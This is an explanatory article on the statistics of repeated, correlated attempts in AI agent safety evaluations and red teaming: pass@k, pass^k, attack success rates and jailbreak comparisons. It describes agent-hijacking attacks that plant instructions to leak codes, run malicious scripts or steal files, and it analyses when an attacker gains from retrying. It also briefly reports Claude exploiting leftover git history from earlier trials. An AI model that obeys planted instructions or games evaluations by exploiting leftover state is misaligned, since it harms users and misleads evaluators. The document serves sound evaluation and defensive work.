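# Evaluating many correlated attempts by AI agents in safety evaluations and red teaming

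## What repeated attempts are and how they are counted

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something dangerous, or whether somebody can make it do something its developer has forbidden. In red teaming, evaluators play the attacker. Much of this testing now concerns agents. An agent is a language model together with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and act on the results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together.

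Agent hijacking is a typical red-team task. Evaluators give the agent a legitimate task from a user and plant hidden instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out those instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes planted instructions to send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient and to download and run a malicious script.

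A task is one goal that either the agent or an attacker targeting the agent tries to achieve. An attempt is one complete try at a task, from a fresh start to a scored outcome. The scorer is the person, program or model that decides whether the attempt succeeded.

A run is one attempt, however many checks a scorer applies to it. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) objects to coding evaluations that put the number of unit tests (small automatic checks of a program) run on a single submission into a formula meant for separate runs, since all of those tests judge the same piece of work. In the paper's counterexample, one submission passes four of its ten tests and another passes two of its five. Both pass 40%, but the misused formula scores them 0.976 and 1.000, only because one test suite is longer.

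The scorer determines what counts as success, and its criteria can be strict. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday assistant tasks, and for most tasks an attempt passed only if it met every criterion on a list covering both correctness and safety. One task was to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed, and 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files the choice was based on. A language model scored 90 of the tasks. When it scored the same 40 submissions repeatedly, six received at least one pass and one fail, so some of the variation between attempts comes from the scorer rather than the agent.

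### Why evaluators repeat attempts

Language models generate their output partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. A single attempt is therefore weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed.

Repeated attempts also matter because an attacker who can easily retry needs to succeed only once. A test that allows one try understates what that attacker can do. CAISI ran five hijacking tasks 25 times each against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The average attack success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. A company whose agent handles customer refunds, by contrast, needs it to get the same request right every time.

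### The measures

A task's success probability, *p*, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds under a fixed setup. It depends on the setup as much as on the task. For example, on the dinner task, the model GPT-6.1 Sol failed only on source naming in eight of nine attempts in one harness (Codex) and in one of nine in another (OpenClaw). Attempts are near-identical when they use the same model, setup and strategy and differ only by chance or in small details.

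**pass@1** is the average share of single attempts that succeed, which is the average of *p* over all tasks.

**pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. If the attempts at a task are independent, so that the result of one does not alter the chances of the next, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*].

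Kulal and colleagues applied the measure to generated programs in 2019. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) added the formula that evaluators now use to estimate it from data.

**pass^k**, read "pass hat k", is the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. With independent attempts,

pass^k = average over tasks of *p*^*k*.

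*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, for customer-service agents, where consistency matters more than an occasional success. If the probability *p* of success on each attempt at a task is 0.75, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%.

**Best-of-n** means making *n* attempts and keeping only the one with the highest score, max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ). If attempts either pass or fail and the scorer is never wrong, the average best-of-n score equals pass@n. Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k as the best of *k* samples picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. A scoring rule turns several outcomes into one score, and it can use the mean or the sum instead of the maximum.

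**ASR@k**, the attack success rate at *k*, is pass@k where success means that an attack worked, so a developer wants it low. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that on one benchmark of planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with probability 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For the older Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%.

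All of these definitions average over tasks last, and the order matters. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that for *k* above 1, putting the overall pass rate into the formula generally gives a different quantity. Chen and colleagues give three coding problems on which their model's success probabilities were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are practically 100%, 84% and 5%, which average to 63%. Using the mean of the three probabilities, 0.358, would instead give 99%, mainly because it overstates the chance of solving the hardest problem.

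### Three attempts at each task: the ShellBench result

ShellBench, published in November 2026, shows how large this effect is with current models. Koc and colleagues ran almost every model in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts per task in each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest average, passed 62.5% of single attempts. At least one attempt passed in 75.1% of its groups of three, and all three passed in 48.8%.

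If every attempt had instead been an independent draw with the same 62.5% chance of passing, at least one of three would have passed in 1 − 0.375³ = 94.7% of groups, and all three in 0.625³ = 24.4%. The real agent gained far less from its extra attempts and passed all three twice as often.

Both gaps disappear if tasks have different success probabilities. In a hypothetical set of tasks, the agent always solves 45%, never solves 20%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 35%.

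| | GPT-6 Astra, observed | One common rate of 62.5% | Invented mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| pass@3 | 75.1% | 94.7% | 75.6% |
| pass^3 | 48.8% | 24.4% | 49.4% |

Retrying does not change the results on tasks that the agent never solves or always solves, so only the middle group's results depend on *k*. The table shows that a spread of difficulties is enough to produce the pattern, but it does not establish that GPT-6 Astra's tasks divide in these proportions, because many other mixes would fit the three figures equally well.

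When evaluators repeat attempts over a varied set of tasks, the results differ from what a uniform success rate across tasks would predict. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on one try and about 25% on all of eight tries. If every task had the same 61% success rate, the second figure would have been about 2%. In CAISI's hijacking test, 25 independent attempts at a uniform 57% would have succeeded at least once practically every time, but the observed figure was 80%. CAISI reported that some of the five instructions worked far more often than others. For Opus 5, 15 attempts at a uniform 0.2% would give about a 3.0% chance of at least one success, instead of 2.0%. The gap is narrower there because, at such low rates, a few extra tries don't bring that chance close to 100%.

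Anthropic writes that by *k* = 10 pass@k approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. This rule of thumb is roughly right for a single task with a moderate success probability, but it fails for the invented mix because of the spread. There, pass@10 is 80% and pass^10 is 45%, and neither would change with a thousand attempts.

### Intraclass correlation

Intraclass correlation measures how strongly the outcomes of two attempts in the same group go together. Write *s* for the average success rate, which is pass@1. When attempts either pass or fail, and are independent once the task is fixed,

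intraclass correlation = Var(*p*) / [*s*(1 − *s*)],

where Var(*p*) is the variance of the success probability across tasks. The denominator is the variance of a single pass-or-fail outcome. It is also the largest value that Var(*p*) can take, which it reaches when every task is either certain or hopeless. The ratio is 0 if all tasks have the same success probability and 1 if the first attempt at a task settles all the others.

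The correlation between attempts at the same task follows from the three ShellBench figures. If *p* is the chance of success on a task and *s* is its average across tasks, the chance that three attempts all fail is the average of (1 − *p*)³, which expands to 1 − 3*s* + 3 × average(*p*²) − average(*p*³). For GPT-6 Astra, that chance is 1 − 0.751 = 0.249, *s* is 0.625, and the average of *p*³ is pass^3, or 0.488. Solving for the average of *p*² gives 0.537. Subtracting *s*² = 0.391 leaves a variance of 0.147, and dividing that by *s*(1 − *s*) = 0.234 gives a correlation of about 0.63.

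A more direct calculation gives the same number. In 26.3% of the groups (75.1% minus 48.8%), the three attempts had mixed results. Two of the three pairs in a mixed group disagree, so two attempts from the same group disagreed 26.3% × 2/3 = 17.5% of the time. Two unrelated attempts with a 62.5% success rate would disagree 2 × 0.625 × 0.375 = 46.9% of the time. Attempts from the same group therefore disagreed about 63% less often than unrelated attempts would.

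The meaning of an intraclass correlation depends on how the attempts are grouped. In ShellBench, each group of three attempts shares a task, a harness and an effort level, so the correlation of 0.63 includes any effect of harness and effort. GPT-6 Astra's average ranged from 55.4% in the Claude Code harness to 65.3% in Pi, but those differences in average account for only about 1% of the variance. A harness may also suit some tasks better than others, which the averages would hide. By contrast, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compares configurations of an agent on one task at a time. It warns that pooling scores from several tasks would count differences between tasks as differences between configurations and push the correlation above its value on any single task.

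Published correlations for agents vary widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tool use, the correlation between attempts at the same question ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. Both models are now old, so the range is more useful than either number.

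Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high intraclass correlation as a sign of a reliable agent, and advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises with it. This advice is hard to accept in general, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a correlation of 0, while one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a correlation of 1. Few people would call the second agent more reliable. Mustahsan and colleagues do acknowledge that a low correlation may mean only that the tasks hardly differ in difficulty.

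### Differences in difficulty and dependence within a task

A correlation of 0.63 can arise because tasks differ in difficulty or because attempts at the same task share something, such as a strategy, a session or a piece of information. These two causes have different consequences for an evaluator.

When attempts are correlated only because tasks differ in difficulty, each task has its own *p*, and attempts at it are like tosses of one biased coin. Milletarì and Kundu build their framework on this case. Someone who does not know which task an agent has drawn should expect a second success after a first, because the task is probably an easy one. If *p* is already known, the first result adds no information about the next attempt. The correlation therefore exists only across the set of tasks, and the formulas above hold exactly for any single task.

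Attempts at the same task can still depend on each other when *p* is known. If a task has a success probability of 0.5, three independent attempts succeed at least once 87.5% of the time, and all three succeed 12.5% of the time. But if the agent makes one plan and uses it for all three attempts, and the plan has an even chance of being sound, then either all three succeed or all three fail. Both figures become 50%, although the success rate of a single attempt is unchanged. An evaluator who ran a hundred attempts with that plan would learn whether it works, but almost nothing about how often the agent finds a working plan.

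A shared environment can also make attempts dependent on one another. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or a shortage of memory can make several runs fail together. In some of its internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the log of changes to the code, left by earlier trials. Attempts are also dependent when an attacker studies each refusal before writing the next message, and later attempts may then have a better chance of success than the first.

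Pass-or-fail results from one group of attempts per task cannot distinguish differences in task difficulty from the effect of a plan shared within each group. The results would look the same whether half the tasks were trivial and half impossible, or all attempts at each task relied on one shared plan with an even chance of working. The ShellBench attempts were separate runs, so difficulty is the more likely explanation for most of the 0.63, though the three percentages alone do not prove it. A second group of attempts at each task, with nothing carried over from the first, would help distinguish the two explanations. Mostly the same tasks will succeed again if difficulty is the cause, but many will switch between passing and failing if the attempts in each group shared a plan that happened to work or fail.

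## Choosing what the attempts should measure

GPT-6 Astra's pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3 on ShellBench are far apart. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Before the first run, an evaluator therefore has to choose a target quantity, the exact probability or average that the reported figure should estimate. This choice determines how many attempts to make, on which tasks, and when to stop. For example, if attempts at a task stop at the first success, the evaluator can't count how often three in a row would have succeeded.

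Many evaluators never explicitly choose what their attempts should measure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related work for often reporting pass@1 alone, and too often from a single run. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators say which claim they are testing: that a model has some capability, that a safeguard resists some attack, or that one model outperforms another. It leaves open how to test a model's own tendency to misbehave, which needs a different measure from those three claims.

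### Can the agent do this at all?

One success is enough to show that an agent can do something, so the right measure of capability is pass@k with a large *k*. The UK AI Security Institute describes such pass rates as the main statistics in its pre-deployment tests. In one analysis, it gave nine models from two developers, released between February 2024 and May 2025, ten attempts at each of 71 security challenges. Each developer's newest model solved 55% of the challenges at least once.

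The number of attempts, *k*, should be larger when even rare successes matter. An agent that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts at a task will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. It needs 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, treats pass@k as an upper bound on performance, which is right if performance means the single-attempt rate. But pass@k is a lower bound on what the agent can do at all, because further attempts can only raise it. Longer attempts can raise it too. OpenAI cites a test by the UK institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

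OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. With independent attempts, this is the cost of one attempt divided by the success probability *p*. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $250 on average, which the people an evaluator is worried about may easily be able to afford.

A score of zero is harder to interpret than a success. One of the nine models refused to engage on at least 30% of its attempts, so the UK AI Security Institute could not tell whether the model could solve those challenges. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

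### Can an attacker with a stated budget get through?

For this question, the measure should be ASR@k, with *k* set to the number of attempts the attacker can make. VentureBeat reports results from the system card (the developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the agent worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, planted instructions succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. "The attack success rate of Opus 4.6" could therefore be from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting, the safeguards and *k*.

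The attempt budget, *k*, should reflect how many attempts the attacker could make. Someone who can send another email without penalty can make hundreds, while someone who loses an account after each failure may get only a few. OpenAI warns that a test with too few resources can miss an attack, and that one with too many can overstate the danger. If the attacker's budget is uncertain, the evaluator can report results for several values of *k*.

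An average over attack goals can also mislead, because it gives every goal the same weight. CAISI notes that its five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task may matter more than a high one on the email task, so a report should give the results for each goal alongside the average.

### How often does the agent misbehave in ordinary use?

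Ordinary users are not trying to make the agent fail, and most requests occur once, so the figure to estimate is the single-attempt rate, *s*, over a sample of realistic uses. OpenAI does this with a method called Deployment Simulation, which takes recent conversations, removes the older model's reply, and has the new model write another. For a version that used roughly 100,000 public conversations, OpenAI notes that a single event corresponds to a rate of 0.001%, and that a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. At that true rate, a test of 1,000 conversations would have a 97% chance of finding no events.

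A developer will also want to know the chance of at least one event over the expected number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the aggregate risk. If use *i* goes wrong with probability *p*ᵢ, and the uses are independent, the risk over *n* uses is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

When each use is a fresh random draw from the same mix of requests, the chance of at least one event in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, where *s* is the overall rate. This formula gives the wrong answer when somebody retries the same task. Suppose that 1% of requests trigger misbehavior one time in ten and the other 99% never do, so that *s* is 0.1%. Over 1,000 different requests, the chance of at least one event is 63%. If somebody picks one request at random and repeats it 1,000 times, the chance is 1%, because 99 requests in 100 never trigger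 misbehavior.

The expected number of events, *n* × *s*, differs from the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. The paper correctly states that this produces one harmful reply a day on average, but a footnote equates that average with the chance of at least one harmful reply, and that chance is about 63%. The two quantities are close only when the expected number is far below one. Once the expected number reaches three, the chance of at least one event is already 95%, and the expected number becomes more useful to report.

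### Does a protection hold every time?

Here a success means that the protection held, and the figure is pass^k, where *k* is the number of attacks the protection must survive. If every attempt ends with the attack either blocked or successful, pass^k equals 1 − ASR@k. Schneier on Security reports a 2.0% attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts, so the model resisted all 15 in 98.0% of cases.

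*DUMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, reports pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all k trials of a task. The overall score falls from 0.722 for one trial to 0.596 for five. It would have fallen to 0.196 if every task had the same 0.722 chance of success and the trials were independent. The agents therefore pass many tasks consistently and fail others repeatedly, and a developer needs to know which tasks those are.

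No finite *k* can show that a protection always holds. Willison (2026) makes this point about an assistant built on Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. Willison took the result as a sign that such attacks have become much harder, but still advised against deploying an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Evaluators often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that one attack works better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of these comparisons are meaningless. It treats each reported rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. For a comparison to be meaningful, it must make sense to compare the two probabilities, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its own probability. The paper compares the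 problem to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for the other. A larger sample would not help, because the two figures measure different things.

Their main example comes from a study by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported a success rate of 89% for one jailbreak and 31% for the other. Huang and colleagues got the 89% by generating 392 responses to each request and keeping the one that a scoring model rated highest, whereas they generated one response per request for the 31%.

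The difference in *k* could produce this gap by itself. If each response had a 0.56% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent responses would succeed 89% of the time. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which the second method also gets 392 chances, which is possible because it generates 500 candidate prompts as it runs.

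They then reran the first method's experiment, with 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. Single responses succeeded about 20% of the time at almost all settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. Raising one request's success probability from 0 to 2% barely changes the average, but it raises that request's chance of at least one success in 49 from 0 to 63%. Two setups can therefore have the same pass@1 and very different pass@k.

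Chouldechova and colleagues also ran an experiment without a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues had scored 17 jailbreaks on whether any of about 50 tries succeeded, but had tried the unmodified requests they used for comparison only once each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of those single tries succeeded. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unmodified requests 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, at least one response succeeded for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and most of the others were below 60%.

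The 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is, because many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and the temperature was unusually high. The scorer also differed from the one Chu and colleagues used, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. But the result shows that a single try is the wrong baseline for a best-of-50 score, since repetition alone may account for much of the apparent gain.

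Two later experiments found the same effect at more ordinary temperatures:

- Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries each, between 50% and 100% had succeeded at least once, depending on the scorer, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%.
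- Angell and colleagues used 313 unmodified requests and a temperature of 1.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share with a harmful response was 1.6% for a single response generated without randomness and 74.0% after 10,000 samples. For Olmo-3-7B it went from 0.3% to 17.9%.

These percentages come from small open models and shouldn't be applied to current frontier systems, though the Opus 4.6 results show that *k* has a large effect there too. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack, and plotting success against the number of attempts. The plot matters because attack methods can change rank as *k* grows.

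Two rates with the same *k* can still measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" both for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works and for the success rate of the single best variant across all requests. Suppose there are two variants and two requests, and each variant works only on a different request. The first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

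### Does pass@k flatter agents?

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* that pass@k makes weak agents look good. Brooker compares an agent to a twenty-sided die that has to land on one particular number. The die succeeds on only 5% of rolls, but its pass@25 is 72% and its pass@100 is 99.4%. A person whose agent works once in ten tries will call it junk, and a job with several steps needs every step to work. Brooker prefers pass^k for such cases, and accepts pass@k only where tasks are simple, evaluators are reliable and no human is involved.

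The die example exaggerates the problem because a die has the same chance on every roll, while an agent's chances differ from task to task. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra gained far less from two extra attempts than a die would have. But pass@k still makes an agent look better than it is when its failures matter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights correctly 70% of the time. Its pass@3 is about 97%, but it handles three requests in a row without a mistake only 34% of the time. Travelers can't pick the best of three bookings, so Brooker is right about this agent.

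When one success is enough to cause harm, the single-attempt figure makes a protection look more effective than it is. A protection that lets through 5% of attacks is 95% effective against one try, but an attacker with 100 independent tries will get past it at least once 99.4% of the time. The right measure is then the probability of at least one success, even if the task is complicated and a human is running the attack.

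Whether any attempt succeeds is also the right question when success is easy to check. A programmer can run tests on 100 candidate programs and discard the 99 that fail, and an intruder knows at once whether a login has worked. When checking is difficult, Brooker's objection applies to dangerous capabilities as well. Pass@100 would count 100 sets of instructions for a hazardous procedure as a success even if only one were correct, though somebody who received them might have no way to tell which one it was.

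### Matching the question to the figure

Besides the scoring rule and *k*, an evaluator has to choose the unit of analysis, which is whatever counts once in the final average. For pass@k, ASR@k and pass^k, the unit is the task, however many attempts it receives. The UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts, but each model's pass@10 is an average over only 71 challenges.

The evaluator must also decide whether the result should describe only the tasks tested or a wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can make the average for a fixed benchmark as precise as anyone likes. More attempts cannot remove the uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark or correct an unrepresentative selection of tasks.

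| Question | Scoring rule | *k* | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do this at all? | At least one success: pass@k | As large as affordable; call the score a lower bound if it is still rising | Task |
| Can an attacker with a stated budget get through? | At least one success: ASR@k | Number of tries the budget allows | Attack goal, in a stated setup |
| How often does the agent misbehave in ordinary use? | Mean of single attempts: *s* | 1 | One use, from a realistic sample |
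| Will it misbehave at least once over *n* uses? | 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, with the expected number *n* × *s* | *n*, the expected number of uses | The whole period of use |
| Does a protection hold every time? | All attempts succeed: pass^k | Number of attacks it must survive | Protected task or scenario |
| Is one attack or model worse than another? | The same rule for both | The same for both, and for unmodified requests | The same tasks for both |

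## How near-identical attempts change the score under different scoring rules

Similarity between attempts raises some scores, lowers others and leaves the rest unchanged, so changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two agents. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, gave a Gemini model and an Opus model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. Gemini passed at least once on 19 tasks and Opus on 17, so Gemini leads on pass@8 by 76% to 68%. But Opus passed all eight attempts on six tasks and Gemini on none, so Opus leads on pass^8 by 24% to 0%.

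Opus was more consistent across attempts, with a mix of passes and failures on 11 tasks compared with 19 for Gemini. Gemini's pass@8 lead of two tasks out of 25 could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that Gemini is better at finding a solution at least once. Opus passed all eight attempts on six tasks and Gemini on none, a difference that is less likely to be luck.

### An example for comparing the rules

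Suppose that a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average, so *s* is 0.1, and that the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly two attempts at the same task agree, is 0.25. Some scoring rules also depend on how the tasks' success probabilities are spread around their average. The Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, is a convenient model of this spread. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives its intraclass correlation as 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). Setting *a* to 0.3 and *b* to 2.7 gives an average of 0.1 and an intraclass correlation of 0.25. More than a third of tasks then have a success probability below 1%, while about one in thirty has a probability above 50%.

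The calculation is the same whether the spread comes from differences in difficulty or from plans shared within groups of attempts. Bay and Yearick justify the calculation with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the attempts makes no difference and the series could continue indefinitely, the results behave as if someone first drew a success probability and then made every attempt independently with that probability.

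They also checked which explanation fits one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using five separate sessions of 256 attempts at each of 500 math problems. Attempts at the same problem had a correlation of about 0.40. Almost all of this correlation came from some problems being harder than others, because each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. This may not hold for an agent that carries a plan or files from one attempt to another.

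### Mean and sum

Let *K* be the number of successes in *k* attempts. Expected values add whether or not the attempts are independent, so the expected value of *K* is *ks* and the expected mean score is *s*. In the example, ten attempts produce one success on average, however correlated they are.

The spread does change. The variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt is *s*(1 − *s*). The variance of the sum contains one such term for each of the *k* attempts, plus a covariance for each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs. Each covariance equals the intraclass correlation, ρ, times *s*(1 − *s*). Adding these terms gives

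Var(*K*) = *k* *s*(1 − *s*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

For ten attempts, the bracket is 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25. The standard deviation of the sum rises from 0.95 for independent attempts to 1.71, and the standard deviation of the mean from 0.095 to 0.171. Results at both extremes become more common. The chance of no successes rises from 35% to 61%, and the chance of five or more rises from about 0.2% to 6%.

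### At least one success

For pass-or-fail attempts, the expected maximum is pass@*k*. Correlation lowers it, and the proof takes three steps.

1. For a task with success probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *k* of at least 2, this is a convex function of *p*, meaning that its graph curves upward and a straight line between two points on it never lies below it.
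2. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The average of (1 − *p*)^*k* over tasks is therefore at least (1 − *s*)^*k*.
3. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives pass@*k* ≤ 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. The two sides are equal only if every task has the same success probability, in which case the correlation is 0.

If one task has a success probability of 0 and another has 0.2, their average is 0.1. The probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 1 on the first task and 0.107 on the second, for an average of 0.554. If both tasks had a success probability of 0.1, that average would be only 0.349. The difference arises because lowering a task's success probability from 0.1 to 0 adds 0.651 to its probability of ten failures, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 subtracts only 0.242.

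For the Beta distribution, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is a simple product:

(*b* / (*a* + *b*)) × ((*b* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1)) × … × ((*b* + *k* − 1) / (*a* + *b* + *k* − 1)).

The probability that all ten attempts fail is 2.7/3 × 3.7/4 × … × 11.7/12 = 0.609. At least one attempt therefore succeeds 39% of the time, compared with 65% for independent attempts.

Each factor in the product is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. The chance of success is 10% on the first attempt, 5% after three failures and 2.5% after nine. It falls because repeated failures suggest that the task is hard or that the attempts share a bad plan, not because the agent has become worse.

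The proof assumes that the attempts share a success probability, so it doesn't cover attempts that deliberately differ, which can do better than independent ones. Suppose that exactly one of two plans works on each task and nobody knows which. Two attempts that each pick a plan at random have a 75% chance of at least one success, while trying each plan once always succeeds.

### Success on every attempt

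When every attempt must succeed, the relevant function is *p*^*k*, which is also convex. Jensen's inequality therefore gives pass^*k* ≥ *s*^*k*, so correlation raises the score. In the example, all three attempts succeed 1.5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. With ten attempts, all succeed 0.1% of the time, compared with one in ten billion if they were independent.

| Scoring rule | Independent attempts | Correlation of 0.25 |
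|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten: expected value | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean of ten: standard deviation | 0.095 | 0.171 |
| Sum of ten: expected value | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sum of ten: standard deviation | 0.95 | 1.71 |
| At least one success in ten | 65% | 39% |
| Three successes in three | 0.1% | 1.5% |

An agent can improve its pass^*k* without succeeding more often by failing on the same tasks every time. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on whether users can predict which tasks it will fail.

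### Why one effective number is not enough

The effective number of attempts is how many independent attempts would give as precise an average as the correlated ones did. It follows from the variance formula:

effective number = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ].

Ten attempts in the example have an effective number of 10/3.25, or 3.1. This is the right figure for estimating the average over all tasks from attempts at one randomly chosen task. It never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 4 here, however large *k* becomes.

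The effective number is only a rough substitute for *k* in the pass@*k* formula. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers the same expression as a heuristic for the number of attempts that count, and calls it crude. The paper is right that similar attempts reduce the chance that at least one succeeds. Shah, Yang and colleagues trained models to follow a different strategy on each attempt. On school math problems, this raised pass@*k* by an average of 3.4% for Qwen 2.5-7B without lowering pass@1, although a third model they tested got worse.

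But the expression gives the wrong number for pass@*k*. In the example, it gives 1 − 0.9^3.1, or 28%, while the true figure is 39%. Reaching 39% with independent attempts that each have a 10% success rate would take 4.7 attempts, the solution to 1 − 0.9^*m* = 0.391. Ten attempts are therefore equivalent to 3.1 independent ones when the score is a mean and 4.7 when it is a maximum.

The error grows with *k*. Because the effective number can't exceed 4, the shortcut never gives more than 34%. The true chance of at least one success is 68% after 100 attempts and 84% after 1,000.

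The shortcut also fails on real data. Bay and Yearick analyzed 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition math. The model succeeded on 27% of attempts, with a correlation of 0.48, so the effective number of attempts was about 2.1. The shortcut would put pass@10,000 at 48%, but the model solved 98% of the problems at least once. Bay and Yearick therefore use the effective number only for the mean and treat pass@*k* separately.

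Replacing 3.1 with 4.7 is not a general solution either, because 4.7 depends on the Beta spread. Two other spreads have the same average of 10% and the same correlation of 0.25:

- About 31% of tasks have a success probability of 32.5%, and the rest are impossible. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 30% of the time.
- About 2.7% of tasks are certain to succeed, and the rest have a success probability of 7.5%. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds 55% of the time.

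These are the lowest and highest values possible for any spread with this average and correlation. The ten attempts are equivalent to 3.4 independent attempts in one case and 7.7 in the other. The average and correlation fully determine pass@2 and pass^2, but with three or more attempts, the score also depends on other features of the spread. An evaluator who wants pass@*k* therefore has to calculate it from the results for each task.

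### Penalties for failure

A scoring rule may also penalize failures. If each success adds *R* points and each failure subtracts *c* points, the total is *RK* − *c*(*k* − *K*). This is linear in *K*, so its expected value is *k*[*Rs* − *c*(1 − *s*)] at any correlation. With a reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, ten attempts in the example score one point on average. Correlation only raises the standard deviation of the total, from 10.4 to 18.8 points.

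The result is different if only one success counts. An attacker who needs to break into an account once gains nothing from doing it again, but each failure may cost money or increase the risk of discovery. Suppose a success earns 20 points, each failure loses 1, and the attacker stops after one success or ten failures. Independent attempts would earn 7.2 points on average, but the correlated attempts earn 0.6, because they are less likely to include a success and lead to more failures on average.

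The attacker can do better by giving up sooner. Another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 1/21, or 4.8%. That chance is 5% after three failures and 4.3% after four, so the attacker should stop after the fourth failure, which gives an average score of 1.9 points. If the attempts were independent, the chance would stay at 10% and the attacker should continue. A penalty per failure therefore discourages long runs of near-identical attempts if the attacker estimates these chances correctly, but an attacker who wrongly assumes independence will continue too long.

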